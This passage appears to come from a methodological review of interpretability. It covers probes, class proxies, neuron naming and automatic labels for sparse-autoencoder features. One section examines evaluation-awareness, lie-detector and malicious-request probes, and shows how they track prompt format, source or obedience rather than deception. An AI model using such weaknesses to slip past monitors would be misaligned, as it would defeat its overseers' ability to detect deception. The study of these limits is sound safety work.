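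Control accuracy measures how easily a probe can read the word, or the class, from a layer, so selectivity is a poor way to rank probes across different networks. But control accuracy is the right quantity for telling concept detectors from class proxies, because a class proxy needs a readable class. Memorising classes is harmless if the aim is to find out what information a layer contains, but it matters a lot if someone wants to trust the "black wings" score on a crow with white wings. When control accuracy is high, the real accuracy is not enough to show that the score will track wing colour. When control accuracy is low and real accuracy is high, the probe is probably not looking up individual classes, though it may still rely on what similar classes have in common.

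### Classes that the probe has not seen

A researcher can test a probe on unseen classes too, by training it on 150 species and testing it on the other 50. Neuroscientists use the same design, which *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates with a decoder trained to tell red circles from red triangles and then tested on blue ones.

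*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) applies the idea to words in a Czech–English translation model. The method randomly splits the training sentences in half, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on test words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. For word representations that ignore the sentence, a linear probe trained on 50 sentences got 98.5% of seen words right and 74.3% of unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap narrowed to about five points, and for representations that take the sentence into account there was almost no gap (95.8% and 95.9%). Common words nearly always appear in both halves, so the method cannot measure how far the probe memorises them.

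Neural collapse makes it hard for a probe to succeed on held-out species. If the network had learned all 200 species and its layer had collapsed completely, the mean of each held-out species would be at the same angle to all 150 training means. The training means' contributions to the probe's score would cancel, so every held-out species would get the same score. Success on held-out species therefore shows that the layer places species with black wings in similar positions, though it doesn't show why.

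One such reason is family resemblance, as when a model treats an unseen zebra as a kind of horse. The remedy is to hold out whole families, for example by training the probe without any sparrows and then testing it on sparrows. This removes the nearest relatives from the training data, but not cues that unrelated families share. Ducks and gulls belong to different families, but both have webbed feet and appear in front of water, so a "webbed feet" probe that responds to water would pass with gulls held out if ducks remained in the training data.

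A probe's failure on held-out families is also hard to interpret, because the concept may look different there. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with probes that separate true from false statements. Some directions in a language model's activations track truth in many domains, and others in only one. Training on several domains together can recover a general direction even when probes trained on one domain fail on another. A probe trained on too narrow a set of examples may therefore miss a concept that the layer does represent.

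Both designs need many classes. If the probe tends to classify a species' photographs either all correctly or all incorrectly, an accuracy of 80% on 50 held-out species has a standard error of about six percentage points, no matter how many photographs there are of each.

### Comparing photographs within a class

With instance-level labels, a researcher can hold the class fixed. The species with 36 photographs of red birds and 24 of brown birds gives 864 pairs of one red and one brown bird. The share of these pairs in which the red bird has the higher "red" score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a reversed ranking. Computing the AUROC within each species and then averaging keeps differences between species from affecting the result. A pure class proxy gets 0.5, however accurate it is on the whole dataset.

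Noisy labels lower the AUROC even for a perfect detector. At the error rate of about 9% estimated earlier for CUB's workers, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 0.91 in a species where half the birds have the concept. If only a tenth have it, nearly half of the photographs labeled "present" are false positives, and the perfect detector gets 0.76. A within-class AUROC of 0.7 for a rare concept may therefore be a good result, and it helps to calculate what a perfect detector would get with the same labels before judging the probe.

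A probe that passes this test is not a pure class proxy, but it may still rely on other cues that vary with the concept within a class. The comparison of cars with and without visible wheels has the same limit. The test also covers only species in which the concept varies.

### Language-model probes that follow topic or format

In text, the dataset, topic or prompt template often serves as the class. Many training sets for probes have only two sources, one for each label, so every difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that positive and negative texts also differ in topic, wording and audience, so it compares positive and negative texts about the same event.

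Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes that supposedly detect whether a language model is being evaluated or is helping a real user. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova built all four combinations of purpose and layout, for instance by rewriting users' messages as multiple-choice questions, and matched the lengths of the two standard training sets. Each figure is the share of prompts that a probe on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called "evaluation":

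| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on layout. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had practically no effect, so the probe was detecting the template rather than the style.

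Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four combinations learned the purpose of a prompt, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and all the conversational test items came from one dataset. A linear probe can learn any grouping of a handful of sources in a layer with thousands of dimensions, so this probe may have learned which sources count as evaluation. It also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as "evaluation". Testing it on sources absent from its training data, in both layouts, would help show whether it learned purpose or source.

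Beating a random direction does not show that a probe detects a concept rather than the class. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a trained probe, which has an AUROC of at least 0.7, with random directions, which stay near 0.5 in all six models. The test prompts come from one evaluation dataset and one collection of chats, so a probe that only told the two collections apart would also pass this test. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training, requires a stricter comparison, not only with random labels but also with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets.

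Probes for malicious requests have had a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes trained with a standard set of harmless instructions were 99–100% accurate on four collections of malicious requests, but only 18–37% accurate on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. The study attributes the original accuracy to the phrasing of instructions and trigger words.

Testing a probe on held-out topics does not distinguish a concept detector from a class proxy if all the topics share a template. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on each of three subjects in turn (geography, science and history) and tested it on the other two. All six transfers gave an AUROC of 1.000. *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned the surface structure common to the deceptive prompts, and that a stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

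von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out tests of this kind on eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. In this form the system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the role, gives away the label. They therefore also placed both answers after the same flat-earther prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including a new one of their own, were:

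| What the probe was trained on | Prompt gives away the label | Same prompt for both answers | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements after the same kind of request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
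| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes score about equally well in the first column, but their scores in the second differ according to their training data. The two whose training prompts differed between honest and dishonest examples fell below chance, while the two whose training prompts did not differ this way hardly changed. Yet all four ranked the answers nearly backwards in the last test, which suggests that they had learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. In ordinary training data, a true answer is usually also the one the model was supposed to give.

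The same confusion can also make a probe miss information that is present. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero on contexts where it deceived, while probes trained on both kinds reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. The low score therefore came from the choice of training examples.

The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues differs from the others because its training data includes orders to answer wrongly, which break the correlation. Its perfect score in the last column is less impressive than it looks, since they designed the training data to remove the confusion that this column tests. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the role-play answers played no part in training. But these controls reveal only the confusions that someone thought to include. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?"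 probe was nearly perfect in all three of their tests for specific confusions, including the one about obedience, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

Some probes pass a comparison that holds the topic fixed. *CG-Probes* (2026) used pairs of questions on the same topic to test probes that grade patients' questions to a medical system. For two of the properties graded, a change of grade moved the probe's score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as a paraphrase that kept the grade the same, and in the expected direction in 94–99% of cases. The study also shuffled the labels among the questions, which reduced the probes to chance. A probe that followed only the topic would have dropped to chance too, so the shuffled test can't rule one out, but such a probe would have failed the paired test.

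## Choose the dataset, candidate names and score used to name a unit

To name a unit, such as a neuron or a dictionary feature, a researcher looks for the word that fits it best, whereas in probing she starts with a concept and looks for a direction that fits it. Naming requires a dataset, a list of candidate names and a score for how well each name fits the unit. A poor choice of any of these can lead her to name a stripe detector "zebra" or a zebra detector "striped".

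### How Network Dissection names a neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard procedure for images in *Network Dissection*. They merged several annotated datasets into Broden, which has labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

The method works on convolutional networks, which apply each unit at every position in the image and so produce a coarse map of activations for it. Naming a unit takes four steps:

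1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region M where the unit is above the threshold.
3. For each concept c, compare the marked regions with the regions L_c that carry the concept's label, summing over images. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L_c| / Σ|M ∪ L_c|, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
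4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

The sums in step 3 include only images that have some label of the same category as c. Broden takes its texture labels from one source and its object labels from two others, so a photograph labeled "zebra" has no texture label and doesn't count for or against "striped". The unit's scores for these two competing names therefore come from different photographs.

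*Network Dissection* contains a confusion of this kind. A person described one unit in a scene classifier as responding to horizontal lines, while the procedure named it "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues treat these as different descriptions of the same visual concept, but the first names a property and the second a category of object. Only a detector of horizontal lines should also respond to a striped shirt.

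### Why the threshold can favour the class

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even in the most interpretable network only a small fraction of units reach it. How lenient the cut-off is depends on how much of the images the concept covers. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels cannot match a much larger region well, since the IoU is at most the smaller area divided by the larger. If the concept also covers 0.5%, the unit passes once about 8% of its active area lies on the concept. If the concept covers 10%, the figure is 81%, and a concept that covers more than 12.5% cannot pass at all. (These figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the images used for that concept.)

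This favours class names whenever a class covers a smaller area than the concept it displays. Suppose striped things cover 2% of the pixels in a collection, zebras cover a quarter of that, and every image has both kinds of label. A perfect stripe detector may still respond most strongly to zebras, whose stripes have the highest contrast. Its top 0.5% of activations then fall exactly on the zebras, as a zebra recogniser's would:

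| Unit | Share of pixels marked | IoU with "zebra" | IoU with "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe detector, strongest on zebras | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Zebra recogniser | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Stripe detector, strongest on zebras | 2% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Zebra recogniser, next strongest on horses | 2% | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Both units get the name "zebra" at the standard threshold, but a threshold that marks a larger share of the pixels distinguishes them. It is therefore worth repeating the naming at several thresholds and distrusting a name that changes. Bau and colleagues report that varying the IoU cut-off doesn't change their ranking of networks, which is reassuring about how many units get a name but isn't evidence about which name each unit gets.

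### The same neurons named from two collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues named the neurons of a scene classifier twice, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, and the names often depended on the dataset. Of the 123 neurons that passed the cut-off with both datasets, 60 got very different names according to the main text and 69 according to the supplement, presumably because deciding whether two names are "very different" takes some judgment.

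A neuron might get two names because it has two meanings. To check this, they took the 69 neurons and calculated the IoU of each name on the other collection as well. Five examples:

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | IoU of the two names on ADE20k | IoU of the two names on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | pool table | airplane | 0.135 and 0.000 | 0.002 and 0.079 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 and 0.011 | 0.000 and 0.171 |
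| 446 | pool table | TV monitor | 0.193 and 0.000 | 0.006 and 0.086 |
| 337 | water | boat | 0.072 and 0.031 | 0.053 and 0.109 |
| 305 | waterfall | mountain | 0.057 and 0.049 | 0.000 and 0.047 |

Only seven of the 69 neurons, including the last two in the table, had a second name that scored above 0.04 on the same collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that multiple meanings do not explain the disagreement.

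The check is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, ADE20k uses the words "plane" and "autobus" where Pascal has "airplane" and "bus". All 13 neurons in the check that Pascal named "airplane" or "bus" score exactly 0.000 for that word on ADE20k, which suggests that the check used a label that ADE20k doesn't have. Second, IoU is limited in the way described above. If pool tables covered 0.001% of Pascal's pixels, a neuron that was active on every one of them could still score no more than 0.002. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to a rare object and still score low for it. Neuron 47 may respond to both pool tables and airplanes, or to some shape or surface they share. Showing it equal numbers of both would test this.

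Seven of the 123 neurons are named "pool table" with ADE20k, but the same seven have seven different names with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. "Pool table" is probably just the closest match in ADE20k for several quite different units, since a scene classifier is unlikely to have seven neurons that each detect pool tables and a different second concept.

Directions fitted to concept labels, as in TCAV, also depended on the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts that were common enough in the combined data, fitted one vector per concept on each collection, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged only 0.078. For "sofa" it was −0.009, even though the two vectors detected sofas in their own collections with AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.912.

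Two vectors with a low cosine may still detect the same thing, because activations are strongly correlated with one another and classifiers with very different weights can give nearly the same scores. A more direct test would be to apply the ADE20k vector to Pascal's images and the Pascal vector to ADE20k's. If the ADE20k vector for "sofa" fails to find Pascal's sofas, it detects something specific to ADE20k's living rooms.

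Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they keep the network's features, retrain only its last layer on the new dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions, and check how often the two sets of predictions agree. They agreed for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20k is the better match for this network.

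Their advice makes sense for describing how the network behaves on familiar inputs. It is risky for telling a concept from a class, because a dataset that resembles the training data also reproduces its correlations. If nearly every striped thing in the training data was a zebra, a similar dataset would hide the shortcut that the researcher is looking for. A better dataset has the same kind of photographs as the training data but many more of the exceptions, such as striped sofas and zebras with their stripes out of view.

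### Text collections as hidden classes

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in a language model. In each of four sources, they looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those in novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these sources would have found a convincing name for the neuron.

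Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction. Across the four sources of sentences, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from different sources occupy separate regions, so a linear classifier can easily identify a sentence's source. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. Any direction, even a random one, has a cluster of related sentences at its far end, and the cluster differs from region to region. In effect, the source acts as a class, and the unit's name describes a cluster within it.

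Finding a clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore almost no evidence that the unit detects the theme. A simple control is to put random directions through the same naming procedure. Bau and colleagues did something close to this for images. They randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, which preserves all the information but mixes the units together. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original units in that layer do have some special relation to Broden's concepts. The two results don't contradict each other, since the networks differ and matching a concept by IoU is harder than finding a theme in ten sentences. But the rotation shows only that the names are better than chance, and "zebra" and "striped" may both be better than chance for the same unit.

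### Which words are on the list

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. Such a unit may also score well under the wrong name. Without "zebra" among the candidate names, the zebra recogniser in the example above gets the name "striped" with an IoU of 0.25, six times the cut-off, and the result does not show that a better name was missing.

The opposite happens when the list is full of categories. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used Network Dissection, with the same 0.04 cut-off, to name 512 directions in an image network. It found 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures and 11 parts. Scene labels such as "bathroom" cover the whole image, so 61% of the names are classes in the strict sense. They may be good names, but finding 269 "concepts" doesn't show that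 the network breaks its inputs down into properties.

The images chosen to represent a word matter as much as the word itself. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, found that Broden's texture images for "striped" were patches of animals, such as tigers and fish, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" were clothing, materials or computer drawings. A unit that responds to animal skin could therefore be named "striped", and one that responds to fabric could be named "dotted".

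Their remedy was to generate new concept images with a text-to-image model, using prompts suited to the task. For zebras, the prompt was "white animal with black stripes". The resulting explanations closely matched the expected ones for all five animal classes tested, with average similarities above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. But each class had its own prompt, and the method replaced a badly matched concept with one that is hard to tell from the class. The zebra prompt effectively describes a zebra, so a network that recognised only whole animals would also match the zebra photographs to the generated images.

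A very long list of candidate names doesn't solve the problem. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named dictionary features of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions, using the 20,000 most common English words as candidates. To name a feature without labeled images, they took the vector it contributes to the reconstructed image representation and chose the word whose CLIP text representation was closest in direction.

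Many names looked apt, including "striped", "turquoise" and "asleep". But when Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridge" from the list, two features that had shared it became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. The procedure always returns the nearest available word, however far away it is. They also found a "plane" feature that was active on an airport terminal, and they attribute such cases to correlations that CLIP has learned.

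They then built a classifier on these features to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The bird-related features it used for "landbird" were called "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and those for "waterbird" were "gull" and "ducks". They attribute these names to a lack of detail about bird parts in both the vocabulary and the images used to train the sparse autoencoder. Captions probably contribute too, since people usually caption a photograph of a gull with "gull", not "webbed feet". Keeping only the bird-related features improved accuracy on landbirds in front of water from 71.3% to 86.6%, so these features evidently follow the birds more than the background. The names may be accurate, but they explain a class by its subclasses, such as "waterbird" by "gull".

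### Scores for names that nest

Once the inputs and words are fixed, the score decides between names that overlap. The neuron from earlier that fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, is a convenient test case. Oikarinen and colleagues score its possible names in three ways, and the last column adds the correlation between having the label and activating the neuron:

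| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every picture has that label, so it cannot vary with anything.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the name as a prediction of it. So their "recall" is the share of activating inputs that have the concept, and their "precision" is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Some papers use the two terms the other way round, which fits if the neuron is seen as a detector for the concept.

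People measure recall in this sense when they show raters a unit's strongest examples and ask whether a name fits. Bau and colleagues validated their names this way, and raters accepted 71% of the names in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. Rao and colleagues also showed only top examples in their user study. Such tests can't distinguish between nested names for a zebra recogniser, because striped shirts and brown horses never appear among its top examples.

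Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores against both kinds of naming error. The Missing Labels Test takes the labels for a unit's correct name and deletes half of the positive ones at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, which imitates a name that is too generic. A usable score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on real units in image and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

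Of 18 scores, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed. The figures below are for real units:

| Score | Fell when half the labels were removed | Fell when the labels were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
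| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |

F1 and IoU always rank names in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so there is no reason to report both.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept is present in a share p of the inputs. If the number of inputs labelled with the concept is then doubled, accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − p, because the only mistakes are the added labels. AUROC falls to 1 − p/(2(1 − p)). Both drops approach zero as p shrinks, since the many inputs that neither have the concept nor activate the unit count as successes. IoU excludes those inputs and falls to 0.5 however rare the concept is. Correlation falls to √((1 − 2p)/(2(1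 − p))), which approaches 0.71 as p shrinks.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Accuracy | AUROC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.704 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

A dictionary feature active on one input in a thousand would therefore get an AUROC of 0.9995 under a name that covers twice as many inputs as it should. This doesn't count against the within-class AUROC for probes, which measures whether a score carries any information about one given concept, not which of several names fits best.

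Instead of scoring all inputs, researchers often score a sample, with half taken from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and half chosen at random, particularly when a language model writes the descriptions. The last row of the table of test results shows that correlation fails on such a sample, although it passes both tests on the full data. With so many strongly activating inputs, it behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling these inputs is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it.

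They also compared the scores on units whose correct names they knew, checking whether correct pairs of unit and name scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suspect that scores based on the raw activations, such as correlation and cosine similarity, tend to do better because a threshold for what counts as active discards information and no single threshold suits every unit. The zebra example above is consistent with this. One weakness of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to a unit's activation changes the score.

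Most units in this comparison were output neurons of classifiers, whose correct names are class names. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may differ from these. A further concern for identifying class proxies is that a score that reliably selects "zebra" for a zebra neuron may not select "striped" for a stripe neuron.

### When two names have the same labels

Passing both tests is necessary for a good score, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, but not sufficient. Every score in their framework is a function s_M(a, c) of two lists, the unit's activations a and the labels c for a candidate name. If two names have identical labels on the dataset, then

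s_M(a, c_zebra) = s_M(a, c_striped)

for every unit and every score. No choice of formula can help. On the class-level labels of CUB, any two attributes shared by the same set of species are indistinguishable in this way, and each is indistinguishable from the set of species itself.

Names with nearly identical labels are more common and easier to overlook. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, stripes are visible on 98 of the 100 zebras and in 18 other photographs. A perfect zebra recogniser therefore has an IoU of 1 with "zebra" and 98/118 = 0.83 with "striped", while a perfect stripe detector has an IoU of 1 with "striped" and 0.83 with "zebra". Either unit would get a high score even if only the wrong name were tested. If all 100 zebras had visible stripes and the only other stripes were on a shirt in one photograph, the wrong name would score 0.99, and the two names could be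 told apart only by the unit's response to that photograph.

The Missing and Extra Labels Tests don't cover this situation, because they halve or double the labels, and in most photograph collections going from "zebra" to "striped" changes the labels much less than that. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories instead of random additions and got essentially the same results, so the scores that pass can tell "dog" from "animal" when the dataset contains plenty of other animals.

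No name matches a real unit perfectly, so chance can easily decide between two close candidates. It helps to report the runner-up as well as the winner, and to count the inputs on which their labels differ. Resampling the inputs with replacement 1,000 times and repeating the naming each time shows how often the winner changes. If "striped" beats "zebra" in only 600 rounds, the dataset is not enough to choose between them. A name that wins in every round can still be wrong, because resampling can't add inputs the dataset lacks, such as striped shirts.

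### Reading features through a tree of classes

ImageNet, the most widely used dataset for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes but no labels for properties such as stripes. Its classes do belong to WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the specific to the general. For example, WordNet lists a Pembroke corgi as a kind of corgi, and a corgi as a kind of dog. Some researchers use this hierarchy as their list of candidate names.

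One way is to use the broader categories as concept labels. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) selects 55 categories, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and labels each image with every category that includes its class. These are again class-level labels, so a model that recognises the class can predict all 55 from the class alone.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the tree to interpret features after training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image network that learned without class labels. For each dictionary feature k, they collect the set C_k of ImageNet classes on which it is active and find the narrowest WordNet category h that includes them all. If L(h) is the set of ImageNet classes under that category, then

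coverage = |C_k| / |L(h)|.

One feature in layer 24 was active on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119 (7 of 59 classes). Ninety features in layer 36 were active on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. Each matched a WordNet category exactly, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

Because C_k always lies inside L(h), coverage is the IoU between the two sets. Unlike the IoU in Network Dissection, it requires the category to include every class on which the feature is active. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises a feature heavily for a single stray class. A feature active on all 59 bird classes and one lizard class would need a broader category, and if that category had 300 classes, coverage would drop from 1 to 0.2. Taking the best IoU over all categories would instead give "bird" a score of 59/60.

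A second study by the same group, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison across all layers:

| Units | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The dictionary features clearly do better than random vectors, but part of the difference may have nothing to do with the tree. A feature that is active on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that are rarely active, while random vectors have no such tendency. Some of the 479 features may be active on only one class, and for them the tree contributes nothing to the match. The lack of matches among DINOv2's own 61,440 neurons is also limited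 evidence, because fewer than one match would be expected at the rate for random vectors.

A random-grouping control would account for the difference in sparsity. For each feature, the researcher draws random sets with the same number of classes as C_k and calculates their coverage. Suppose the tree has 100 categories with exactly two ImageNet classes. A random pair of classes would have a 100/499,500 chance of matching one of them, or about 1 in 5,000. If all 12,288 features in layer 36 were active on two random classes, two or three would match by chance, far fewer than the 90 that did. Over all 491,520 features, however, chance could produce almost 100 matches, so the control is more important for a network-wide total than for the layer 36 result.

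A shuffled-tree control keeps the features unchanged and moves the classes to different places in the tree, so "whale" might contain a teapot and a terrier. The number and size of the categories stay the same. A one-class feature still has a coverage of 1 after shuffling, and so does a feature that is active on all 1,000 classes. Subtracting the average number of matches over many shuffled trees therefore removes every match that the shape of the tree guarantees. Neither study by Olson and colleagues includes this control.

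*What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) shows how to build a shuffled hierarchy, though for a different purpose. It trains a small network on DINOv2 features to place images from related classes close together, using either the real hierarchy or a shuffled one. The shuffle keeps the number of classes in each parent group and the number of parent groups in each larger group, but moves every class to a different parent. Training with the real hierarchy gave better results in all three runs and raised the average retrieval score across the levels by 0.168 compared with the shuffled one. The benefit in that setting therefore depends at least partly on which classes are grouped together. The study used only one shuffled hierarchy, but a naming study could easily use a thousand because recomputing coverage takes much less computation than retraining a network.

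Both controls would probably confirm that many features in DINOv2's later layers follow real groups of classes, but they would not show that the features follow WordNet. Closely related animals also tend to look alike and live in the same places, so a network that grouped classes only by appearance and background would match many WordNet categories too. A more demanding control would compare WordNet with a rival tree, built by clustering the classes by colour, texture and background, and focus on cases where the two trees disagree. For example, whales look more like sharks than like dogs, but WordNet groups them with dogs as mammals. DINOv2 has separate features for whales and for sharks and rays, which counts against the idea that it detects only large grey animals in blue water. But these features attracted attention because they fit WordNet's tree, and others among the 12,288 features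 may respond to both groups.

If the whale feature passes all these checks, "whale" is a good name for it, but it is still the name of a class, one level above "killer whale" and "grey whale". Olson and colleagues also show heat maps in which the feature responds to the animals' bodies, so the sea is unlikely to explain its response to those images. The feature could still be detecting tail flukes or smooth skin, because ImageNet's class labels can't separate these from whales. To separate flukes from whales, the researcher needs photographs of whales with their flukes out of sight or, better, pairs of images that differ only in the flukes.

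## Check the labels a language model writes for dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That is too many for people to name by hand, so researchers give the examples that activate each feature most strongly to another language model, which writes a short description called an automatic label. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that scale, people read only a small share of the labels and rely on automatic scores for the rest.

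### From activations to a scored label

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model. For an activation vector a, it computes the features f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ sets most values to zero, and the reconstruction â = W_dec f + b_dec. Training brings â close to a while keeping few features active at once.
2. Run a large text collection through the model. For each feature, save the passages that activate it most strongly and mark the tokens (words or pieces of words) where it fires.
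3. Show these passages to a language model and ask what they have in common.
4. Give the resulting label to another language model, the judge, together with new passages, and ask it where the feature fires. The score measures how well its answers match the real activations.

Step 4 has several versions. In simulation, the judge predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced alternatives that need less compute. In detection, the judge sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. In fuzzing, the judge is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

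*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simple form of detection. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini describes the neuron's strongest examples, then uses the description to classify 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't (the negatives). The average accuracy was 0.866 for a model designed to have few active neurons and 0.565 for a small conventional model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The meaning of the 0.866 score depends largely on the negatives.

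### How a topic gets into the label

If a feature's strongest examples all come from one topic, they can't show whether the feature responds to the topic or to something more specific within it. The language model that writes the label may then name only the familiar category. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, say that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing its judge to look mainly at the marked words and not to reward explanations that give only the topic of the whole sentence.

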